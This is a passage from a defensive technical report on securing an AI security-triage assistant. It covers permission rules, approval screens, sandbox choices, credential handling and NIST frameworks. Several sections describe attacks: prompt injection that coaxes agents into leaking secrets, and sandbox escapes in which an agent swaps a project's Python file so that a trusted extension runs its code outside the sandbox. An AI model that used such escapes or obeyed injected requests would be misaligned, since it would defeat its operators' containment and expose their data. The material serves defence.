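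Somebody has to write and maintain a new function whenever analysts need one. Malware analysis often requires scripts that nobody foresaw, so the rule table still allows them in the sandbox.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team also has to decide which permissions are dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a test for data theft based on the following premises.

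1. A model follows instructions in the text it reads and can't reliably tell who wrote them.
2. The agent reads untrusted content, so an attacker can give it instructions.
3. The agent can read private data, so the attacker can tell it to collect that data.
4. The agent can communicate with the outside world, so the attacker can tell it to send the data out.

An agent has the *lethal trifecta* when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can use this combination to steal the data, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison does not accept a filter as a substitute, because he considers a product that catches 95 percent of attacks a failure by web security standards.

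The trifecta leaves out attacks that damage something without stealing data, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers some of them by widening the last property. The rule concerns three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

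Meta argues that an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Without A, the hostile text never reaches the model. Without B, the agent has access to nothing valuable that an attacker could steal or damage. Without C, the agent can't carry out the attack. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

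The triage assistant always has property A, because its job is to read untrusted content. It must therefore give up either sensitive access (B) or outside effects (C) unless a person approves. The company can divide the work between two components. The one that reads logs and case notes has A and B, and can't change anything without approval. The disposable browser that opens phishing links has A and C, and holds no company data. Meta also permits a one-way switch within a session, in which the agent finishes its work on the internet and loses outside communication before it gets access to internal systems. A hostile page may still be in the agent's context, but the agent can't send out anything it reads after the switch.

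#### Attacks that need only two properties

Fogel warns that research has already shown attacks working with two of the properties, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which doesn't name the research. Willison praised the rule but soon raised a similar objection in an addition to his post, which he shared on Hacker News as simonw (2025). He argued that untrusted input and the power to change state can cause harm even without access to anything sensitive.

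A defender of the rule could reply that property B includes sensitive systems, so an agent that can isolate a company server already has all three properties. That answers the objection for the triage assistant's fourth tool, but it makes the rule depend on which systems the company calls sensitive. An agent that can only close alerts might not meet the definition, even though closing alerts could help an intruder avoid detection.

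An agent with only A and B can also do harm by giving an analyst a false benign verdict. Meta's Rule of Two excludes misinformation in the agent's response, which Meta classes as lower-consequence. For an operations centre, such misinformation is one of the main risks. The rule is a good minimum for limiting theft and harmful actions, but a team that satisfies it still needs provenance checks.

### What the approver must see

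Anyone deciding whether to approve a held call needs to see more than the tool's name. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found failures of user review in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, and even a short, routine-looking command can start a script that does anything.

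Hossain and colleagues measured the benefit of better information by dividing 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and giving each person six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
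| The user's original restriction and a full event log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The volunteers were not security staff, and half of their requests were harmful, a far higher share than an analyst would see.

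Hossain and colleagues built the on-screen evidence from recorded events, never from the agent's own account. This separation matters even more in security analysis, where the model's summary may repeat an intruder's cover story, as the agent's diagnosis did in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception through a compromised agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and evidence that is easy to check.

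A request to isolate a laptop could look like this:

| Part of the screen | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Isolate laptop FIN-07 | The recorded tool call |
| Effect | One accountant goes offline, and an analyst can reverse it | The company's inventory |
| Verified facts | 212 failed logins, then a success at 02:14 | Fields the server filled in |
| Outsider's text | A username claiming an approved test | The original log field |
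| Model's summary | Password guessing, probably successful | The model |

The raw evidence should come before the model's summary, so that the analyst can form a view first. The approval must apply only to the exact action on the screen. If the model later changes the machine or any other argument, the engine should require a new approval.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts may stop reading them. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of prompts.

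The testers had no project of their own to protect, so analysts guarding their own network might do better. In Anthropic's *auto mode*, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, and it blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had a reason to publish this comparison, since it was making auto mode the default. In a separate evaluation that the company commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. However, the attackers had optimised their text against an older model, and the work of Nasr and colleagues suggests that attackers who could revise it against the current system would do better.

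*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed significantly more than the 17 percent Anthropic had reported at the time, partly because it did not check file edits. Willison agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps is unsafe, but he points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that the classifier let through and wants more independent confirmation. A classifier is useful as an additional check on the triage assistant's actions, but it is too unreliable to replace the fixed rules or human approval for isolating machines.

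Fewer approval prompts do not guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent attempted some actions nobody had requested. One group approved every action separately, while another first wrote general rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested activity blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The experiment compared whole designs, so it doesn't show why the rule-writers approved more. The results suggest that a company should use "never" rules to settle clear cases in advance, as the rule table does for critical machines.

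Suppose the triage assistant handles 60 alerts a day and makes nine calls for each: eight searches or scripts and one request to close the alert. Requiring approval for every call would produce 540 prompts a day. Under the rules in the table, analysts approve only the 60 requests to close alerts, plus an occasional isolation or wider search, and they would have made those 60 decisions anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to keep working, so the software should never turn them into a standing permission.

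Another option is to have the user approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. An analyst could approve one containment plan for an incident, as long as it lists every machine involved.

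### Delay and the damage of a wrong action

While a request waits for approval, a real intruder can continue. Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised, *d* the damage an intruder would do during the wait, and *w* the cost of isolating the machine wrongly. Assuming that the reviewer then decides correctly, waiting costs *pd* on average and automatic isolation costs (1 − *p*)*w*. Automatic isolation is cheaper when

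p > w / (w + d).

Suppose an intruder could do $5,000 of damage from a laptop during the wait for human approval, and isolating the laptop by mistake would cost $200 in lost work. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of compromise exceeds about 4 percent. For a payment server with $20,000 of possible damage and a $50,000 outage, the probability would have to exceed 71 percent.

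An attacker can distort this calculation by planting evidence that raises the model's estimate of *p* for the machine whose loss would do the most damage. The estimate should therefore rest on verified facts, not the model's stated confidence. Rittenhouse and Johnson likewise send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the confidence score, according to Help Net Security. They do let software suspend an agent without human approval if it crosses a set limit. Suspending the triage assistant by mistake does much less harm than isolating a server by mistake, because analysts can work through the queue themselves for a while.

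For incidents involving agents, OpenAI would limit automatic responses to well-bounded actions that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous cases to human judgement. The same principle could justify one exception to the rule table. At night, when an approval might take half an hour, fixed software could isolate an ordinary laptop if verified facts meet a condition the company set beforehand, such as the laptop running a known malicious file. The isolation should end after a set time unless a person extends it, and a limit on how many machines the software can isolate per hour would stop an intruder from using the exception to shut down the whole office. If any other request goes unanswered, the software should leave it unapproved and call a second person.

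## Sandboxes for code, samples and tools

The rule table lets the triage assistant run scripts in the sandbox without asking anyone. A *sandbox* is an execution environment whose limits are enforced from outside the program that runs in it. A program can ignore any limit that depends on its cooperation. For example, the company could set an environment variable (a named setting that programs read when they start) to direct web traffic through its outbound proxy. Most programs would use the proxy, but a hostile script could open a direct connection instead. A firewall outside the sandbox could block that connection by dropping all traffic not addressed to the proxy.

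Where controls are enforced matters again when part of a sandbox fails. The virtual machine that runs code for Claude Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic says two of them work from outside the machine's own operating system, so they would keep working even if hostile code gained full control inside it.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. Programs send it requests, known as system calls, to open files, start other programs or use the network. A bug in how the kernel handles one request can give a program control of the whole machine, so sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they expose.

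- With process restrictions, the program runs directly on the host and the kernel refuses certain requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap and Landlock are among the Linux tools.
- A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel.
- A user-space kernel such as gVisor sits between a container and the host and answers most system calls itself.
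- A small virtual machine, or *microVM*, has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Firecracker is a common program for running them.

*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers because the host still handles some of gVisor's system calls. Kata Containers puts each container in a small virtual machine.

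| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What a flaw can expose | Approximate start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and whatever files and services the rules leave open | The host, through a kernel bug or a missing rule | 6 to 30 ms | Runs the host's own programs |
| Container | The kernel | The host and its other containers | 300 ms | Runs most Linux programs |
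| User-space kernel | The system calls it passes on | The intermediate kernel, then possibly the host | 200 ms | Causes trouble for some build tools |
| MicroVM | The virtualisation software and a few virtual devices | The host, if that software has a bug | 100 ms | Needs hardware support |

The start-up times come from *Sandlock* (2026), in which Wang and Zheng present their process sandbox of the same name. On their workstation, a run in Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds and was 44 times faster than one in Docker, the most widely used container software. The figures for the other tools are best read as orders of magnitude, but they suggest that the strongest isolation isn't necessarily the slowest to start.

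*Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to loading the libraries and data that a script needs, so much of the wait may have little to do with isolation. Restoring a memory snapshot with these already loaded shortened both start-up and total running time in the paper's test on 15,000 scripts.

Isolation can also slow a program once it is running. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40 percent slower. These delays had little effect on the agents, because each reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

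Start-up time is also a poor reason to accept weaker isolation for the triage assistant. If it started three sandboxes for each of its 60 daily alerts, at 300 milliseconds per sandbox, the total delay would be 54 seconds a day. Wang and Zheng, by contrast, had in mind a programmer waiting while an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute.

Compatibility can be a better reason to choose a particular sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five sandboxes for coding agents on Apple computers, including its own. Two passed 19 of 23 capability tests, and the other three passed 12. A security team should therefore try its usual decoders and unpackers in a sandbox before choosing it.

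Containers also leave more room for configuration mistakes that a capable model can exploit. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of escapes through wrong settings, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. The team later found that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated it. A microVM is the safer default for any script that hostile text may have influenced.

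### Samples, generated code and parsers

The triage assistant handles three kinds of program that could harm the company. The first is malware samples, which the analyst assumes are hostile and wants to run. The second is code that the model writes, such as a decoder for an obscured command, which may be harmless, wrong or influenced by hostile text. The third is *parsers*, the company's own programs for reading files, such as unpackers and decompilers. The attacker chooses every byte they read, so a crafted file could exploit a bug in a parser to take control of it.

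Even parsers written for hostile input have bugs. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents whose host software treats everything from inside the sandbox as hostile. Fuzzing, which is automated testing with malformed input, still produced nine findings in code such as the address and file-change parsers, all since fixed. A file can also stop an analysis without taking over a parser, as some samples did in Choi's MARS test by producing too much text.

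These programs need different things, so one shared sandbox would have to grant all of them at once.

| What runs | What it needs | What it must not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sample | A system like the victim's, decoy files, a simulated network | Case data, the internet, other samples |
| Code the model wrote | Copies of the few records it has to process | Any network, the rest of the log store |
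| Parser | One file, with limits on time, memory and output | Any network, any other file |
| Connector to an outside service | That service and the current request | Samples, unrelated records |

A sample that shared a sandbox with the model's decoder could read the log extracts copied there or change the decoder's output. If it shared one with a parser, it could replace the parser and make the next file look harmless.

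Connectors, the programs that link the model to services such as the log store, have to run separately because they need network access. Sandlock can run a task as a series of stages with different limits. One stage can read private data without network access, while another contacts an outside service and receives only what the first stage passes to it. This lets the operating system help enforce the division between quarantined and privileged models.

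The disposable browser for phishing links also needs its own environment, with access to unknown sites but not to the company's network. A proxy like Ghosh's can enforce that limit. It looks up each domain name once, outside the sandbox, and refuses private addresses and the special addresses from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so that an attacker can't point the name to a public server during the check and to an internal machine a moment later.

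### Credentials outside every sandbox

Developers often pass passwords and keys to a program through environment variables, which keeps them off the disk. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* explains that this is reasonable only if no code but the developer's own runs in that environment. An agent that can run commands can print every variable. In six months of assessing agents, the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, found keys in environment variables, command histories and code repositories.

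Blocking the network did not protect those keys. Over several exchanges, the testers created plausible errors, persuaded the agents that a secret was causing them, and received the secret in the chat. The triage assistant could leak secrets in a similar way, because a script's output reaches a model and the model's summary reaches an analyst or a team channel.

The *Secure agent setup* instructions for Apache Magpie, which handles incoming security reports, guard against the same danger. In one example, a report includes a request for the agent to paste the contents of its cloud credentials file "for context". If the file isn't there, this request can't expose the credentials, even if an analyst misses the trick.

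Ghosh's system lets a program use a key without holding it. The sandbox contains only a placeholder. When the program sends a request to an approved service, the proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key, in one specified part of the request and only for that service. On traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder or key anywhere else and removes the key from replies. The triage assistant's reputation lookup and its calls to the model provider could both work this way.

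Hostile code could still misuse the approved service through the proxy, so the key needs narrow permissions too. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a limited session token that it can revoke without affecting the user's own access.

### NVIDIA's guidance

The most detailed list of sandbox controls for agents is NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's AI Red Team published in January 2026. It covers coding agents, but most of it applies to any agent that runs code. The team recommends enforcing the limits in the operating system because software that checks tool calls can't track what happens after a command starts another program.

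It considers three controls mandatory:

- The sandbox must block network connections except to known destinations. This stops data theft and prevents an attacker from opening a remote command line.
- It must block writes outside the *workspace*, the folder that holds the current task. Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as the settings a command line loads at start-up, so writing to one can give an attacker code execution outside the sandbox.
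- It must block writes to the agent's configuration files everywhere, including inside the workspace. These files can define *hooks*, commands that the agent's software runs at set moments, often outside the sandbox. Only a person editing the file directly may change one.

NVIDIA arranges the exceptions in tiers. The organisation's list of forbidden paths comes first, and no user can override it. The agent may read and write anything in its workspace except the configuration files, and it may perform a few named operations elsewhere. A person must approve any other action each time, even if they have approved the same action before.

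The recommended measures address gaps left by the mandatory ones. The sandbox should also block reads outside the workspace. It should cover the whole application, including hooks and helper programs, because many products confine only the command-line tool. NVIDIA prefers a separate kernel in a virtual machine, with gVisor as an intermediate option. It also recommends supplying only the secrets that the current task needs and destroying or rebuilding the environment regularly, such as weekly for virtual machines. Weekly is not often enough for malware analysis, where each case may leave something hostile behind.

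The guidance is based on the team's experience and gives no measured success rates, but the team's later assessments offer some support for it. Where network limits were strict, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

The guidance explicitly excludes false or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. This exclusion includes a false benign verdict from the triage assistant. A script can return a misleading answer without exceeding any limit.

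### When a trusted program acts on sandbox output

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security, July 2026) reports seven ways past the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases the agent did not break the sandbox itself.

One attack on Cursor used a virtual environment, a folder that holds the copy of Python a project uses.

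1. Inside the sandbox, the agent replaced the project's Python program with another file. The rules allowed this because the folder was in the workspace.
2. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, searched the project for copies of Python.
3. The extension ran the file it found, so the agent's code ran outside the sandbox.

In other cases the trusted program was an editor that ran a task file or a hook. Agents could also use Docker's background service, which has broad control over the computer, to do things they were forbidden to do themselves. One Antigravity attack exploited a Seatbelt profile that allowed everything it didn't specifically forbid.

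Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, so it has a reason to stress them, but the vendors' responses support its findings. Pillar lists five of the seven as fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but downgraded them as hard to exploit, since a user would first have to be deceived or trust a project containing injected instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* also reports the downgrade. As with the 2025 flaws in Claude Code, that obstacle offers little protection to a triage assistant.

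NVIDIA's ban on configuration changes would cover the hook and task files, but it would not clearly cover the Python program, which isn't a configuration file. In another attack on Cursor, a rule based on file paths failed to block settings for the version-control program Git because the folder containing them didn't have its usual name. A list of dangerous file names will therefore always be incomplete.

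Sandbox output is untrusted content, even when the company's own script produced it. An attacker may control any code inside the sandbox, and so may have written anything that code leaves behind. A program outside the sandbox has its own permissions, and the sandbox does not restrict what that program does with a file.

For the triage assistant, the controller should accept one small record with fixed fields from each sandbox and refuse everything else. Any free text in the record goes to the quarantined model. Nothing on the host should run, unpack or index the sandbox's other files, and analysts should not open them in an ordinary editor, because that could repeat the Cursor attack on their own machines.

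The host needs to take care when reading even a small record from the sandbox. Ghosh's host software limits the size of each message from the sandbox and checks every path. If the agent has changed a project, a separate program accepts or rejects each changed file before the host writes any of them. Anthropic warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link in a permitted folder can lead outside that folder, so the software must follow the link before it checks the path.

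A tool can have the same weakness if it acts on a folder's contents before the user has agreed to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that exploited this. In the simplest, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook while starting up. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed. An analysis tool should not load any settings from a folder of evidence.

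### Testing, recording and discarding

A team can check a sandbox by running a program inside it that attempts what the rules forbid. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* is a free tool that reports which resources it can reach, including the local connections through which programs talk to services like Docker's. The company's own test for the triage assistant should include at least these attempts:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
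|---|---|
| Connect directly to an outside server, ignoring the proxy | No packet reaches the server |
| Look up an outside domain name | No query leaves |
| Connect to an internal machine or a cloud credential address | Refused |
| Write outside the workspace | Refused |
| Search for a planted dummy key | Nothing found |
| Use all available memory | The sandbox stops and the host keeps working |
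| Contact a permitted service through the proxy | Success |

The last attempt is a control. If it fails too, the network may be down, and the other failures don't show that the sandbox blocked the connections. The team should place the dummy key where the real one is stored on the host.

ControlPlane warns that its tool does not yet handle an agent that alters the report. A person should therefore run the probe without a model and check on a server outside the sandbox that no packets arrived. The team should repeat the test after each update, because a new version can open a path that the old one blocked.

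During a case, software outside the sandbox should record what crosses the boundary. In Ghosh's design, the microVM has no network card, and commands, connections and file changes pass through a few channels on the host. A separate program approves and signs each one, so anyone can later detect changes to the record. One demonstration run produced 102 signed records. The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one that tried to reach a cloud credential address.

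Even a complete boundary record does not show what a program did inside the sandbox, or whether the data it sent to a permitted service was appropriate. Ghosh's software is also an early version that lacks Firecracker's usual extra layer of confinement on the host.

Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Cowork found that their endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers for attacks, couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. An operations centre needs to set up its own recording of activity inside virtual machines before moving malware analysis into them.

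After each case, the controller should destroy the environment and start the next one from a clean image. Shared folders need particular attention, because files written to them remain after the virtual machine is destroyed. A simple test is to leave a harmless marker file during one run and search for it in the next.

### A scoring scheme for sandboxes

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a common way to compare products. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 and a second score for how finely a team can adjust it.

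| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | The program can bypass the limit | A proxy setting that it may ignore |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it for the whole run | A filter on system calls |
| 4 | The thing at risk is absent from the sandbox | No network device |

aliathiullah, in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, reproduces the project's scoring rules. Protection against data theft counts as complete only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B, a cloud service that uses Firecracker, scores 4 for separation but only 1 for credentials, because it passes them to the agent as environment variables. The scheme thus exposes a common mistake, which is to put an agent in a strong virtual machine and hand it a key and an open network.

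The scores are less reliable for ranking products. gVisor and a container with a system-call filter both score 3 for separation, although NVIDIA considers gVisor safer. A Seatbelt profile judged by its documentation would also score 3 until someone found a bypass like the one in Antigravity.

The scheme scores a combination of two products by taking the higher score in each layer. Adding a tool called Warden to E2B raises the credential score from 1 to 2, which gives the combination a rating of complete protection against data theft. But Warden doesn't remove a key left in an environment variable. The higher score is justified only if the stronger control closes the route that the weaker one left open.

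In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI agents reach real systems. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, tries to score one of these environments from public disclosures, which gave too little detail to score most layers. The network layer appeared to earn a 2, which counts as protection under the scheme, but it failed through an unknown flaw in the proxy.

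The article dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and notes that nearly all its product scores were inferred from documentation. It also finds that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails and doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. The project's own probe for checking scores can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox. The seven layers make a good checklist for the triage assistant, but the published scores are claims the company still needs to test.

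### One suspicious script from intake to deletion

Suppose an employee reports an email with a compressed attachment that contains a script. The script has a long encoded block and a comment claiming that the IT department wrote it.

1. *Intake.* Fixed software computes the attachment's hash and stores a read-only copy under that hash, so the sender's file name never becomes part of a path or a command.
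2. *Parsing.* A microVM without a network unpacks the attachment, with limits on time and output size. It returns the file type, the size and the script's text. If it crashes or reaches a limit, the alert goes to an analyst.
3. *Reading.* The quarantined model reads the text and reports an encoding that the standard decoding function doesn't support. It writes a short decoder but has no tool with which to run it.
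4. *Decoding.* The controller asks the policy engine, which allows the decoder to run in the sandbox. A second microVM receives only the decoder and the encoded block. The result appears to be a command that collects saved browser passwords and sends them to a web address. It is untrusted, so the quarantined model reads it and the privileged model sees only a variable name.
5. *Running.* The original script runs in a disposable Windows machine containing a browser profile with invented passwords. A simulated network outside the machine answers its requests and forwards nothing. After 20 seconds, the simulated server receives one of the invented passwords.
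6. *Reporting.* The controller accepts the hash, the attempted destination and the match with the invented password. Software outside the sandbox observed the match, so it counts as a verified fact and raises the alert's priority. The analyst sees the comment about the IT department separately, as the sender's claim.
7. *Deletion.* The controller destroys all three machines with their disks and any snapshots made during the case, and revokes the case's credentials. It keeps the original attachment, the decoder and the boundary record.

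If the script had done nothing in step 5, the alert would have stayed open. An analyst could then rerun the stored copy of the attachment on a fresh machine with a different clock setting or a longer time limit.

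## How risk-management frameworks structure the choice of controls

Building every control described so far would make a company's triage assistant safer, but it would be expensive. Some controls overlap, and others take up analysts' time every day. The company must also decide who is accountable for the damage when hostile text gets through despite the controls. Risk-management documents help with these decisions, but they do different jobs, although people often cite them as if they were interchangeable.

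| Kind of document | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | How should we decide, and who is responsible? | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Control catalogue | Which safeguards could we use? | NIST's SP 800-53 |
| Threat list | What could an attacker do to us? | OWASP's top-ten lists, MITRE ATLAS |
| Certifiable standard | What must we show an outside auditor? | ISO/IEC 42001 |

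The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance that many private companies follow voluntarily. It also writes *profiles*, which apply a general framework to one setting, and *overlays*, which select controls from a catalogue and adapt them to one kind of system.

Since autumn 2026, NIST's web pages have used "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to change the term. The new term has the same legal meaning for now, and agencies need not alter older documents, so readers will find both names for the same work.

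### The four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to everything an organisation does about AI risk, while the other three can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

Under *Govern*, the company names an owner for the triage assistant, probably the head of the operations centre, and decides who may add a tool, who may change the policy engine's rules and who may accept any remaining risk. If it has not decided who may accept risk, an engineer who loosens a rule to clear a backlog accepts the risk for the whole company, perhaps without noticing.

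*Map* means describing the system and its surroundings. The table of log fields that an outsider can fill, the list of four tools and the four harms are all part of this. The owner should add the people and companies that a technical description leaves out, such as the model's supplier and the accountant who loses a morning's work when the assistant isolates her laptop.

*Measure* means testing the assistant and tracking the results. The owner needs the attack success rate for each harm, measured on the company's own logs, and the share of ordinary alerts the assistant handles correctly. Under the framework, organisations should also write down the risks they can't or won't measure, such as how often a skilled attacker will target the triage assistant.

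*Manage* covers what the company does with the results. It can reduce a risk, transfer it (for instance to an insurer), avoid it by removing a function, or accept it. The company also needs a way to shut the assistant down. Some participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that isolating one host may not stop a compromised agent that has access to several services. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop report says that limiting the agent's authorisation and revoking its credentials need more attention, and that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss a prompt injection. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work, so the triage assistant's owner has to write the shutdown procedure without the update.

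The framework does not define an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about whether the assistant may close alerts on its own.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still current, although NIST is revising it. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those changes affects how a company should treat hostile input, but the revision may include others.

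### NIST's profiles and overlays

#### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 to help organisations identify risks specific to generative AI and choose actions against them. It covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions, arranged under the four functions. Direct and indirect prompt injection fall under information security, and one suggested action is to have people attack the system to see whether injections work.

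For the triage assistant, the profile is most useful for suggesting what to do under the *measure* function. It was written before most companies gave models tools, and it offers little help in deciding, for example, which machines an agent may isolate.

#### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different document, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes the results that a security programme should achieve, such as access permissions that follow least privilege. The profile adds considerations about AI to these results. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft applies three focus areas to the existing framework and gives each result a priority from 1 to 3.

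NIST describes those areas as securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. The triage assistant belongs in the first two, because it is both an AI system that attackers can reach through any login form and a defensive tool. A company that treated it only as a defensive tool would miss the profile's advice on securing AI systems. National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) notes the draft's emphasis on data provenance and on human oversight of actions taken through AI, both of which matter for triage.

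The profile is still provisional. NIST released the draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and held three working sessions on it in April and May. A workshop report published in August (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft, and in mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". A team can borrow the profile's structure now, but its wording could still change, so it isn't suitable for a contract.

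#### Control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, with over a thousand entries including optional enhancements. NIST plans overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five: for assistants built on generative models, predictive models, single agents, multi-agent systems, and developers. The triage assistant would come under the single-agent overlay, or the multi-agent overlay if the company splits investigation and response between two agents.

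These overlays would protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional aims of computer security. Of the four harms, a data leak is a loss of confidentiality, a false verdict or a harmful action is a loss of integrity, and an aborted analysis is a loss of availability.

The work is well behind its first schedule. After publishing a concept paper in August 2025, NIST aimed to release the first overlay as a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026, it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning models that score or classify rather than write. NIST (2026) intended the outline's content for two later reports. In early December 2026, the project page still listed only the concept paper and the outline, so the agent overlay that the triage assistant needs did not exist.

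The underlying catalogue is usable in the meantime. It was written for computer systems in general, and several of its entries closely match controls from earlier sections.

| Control for the triage assistant | Entry in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| Labels that limit where data may go | AC-4, information flow enforcement |
| Credentials for one case | AC-6, least privilege |
| Two people approving the riskiest actions | AC-3(2), dual authorization |
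| An outbound proxy that refuses unlisted destinations | SC-7(5), deny by default, allow by exception |
| A disposable machine for samples and links | SC-44, detonation chambers |
| Attacks on the assistant by the company's own testers | CA-8, penetration testing |

None of these entries covers the risk that an isolated model will still return a false verdict, or the need for an approver to see verified facts before the model's summary. The purpose of an overlay is to supply that knowledge.

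#### Tenets for agent identity

NIST's most specific recent advice on agents came in a blog post of 27 October 2026, which sets out ten tenets for managing their identities and is summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, which is the division between a policy engine and a model. People should step in when the stakes are high, and the agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions.

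The post says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and that stopping a confused deputy takes several of these measures together, including least privilege and access decisions made by fixed rules. This matches the test results for filters and labels. NIST also acknowledges that standards and technology can't yet meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

### Threat lists, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NCSC's advice

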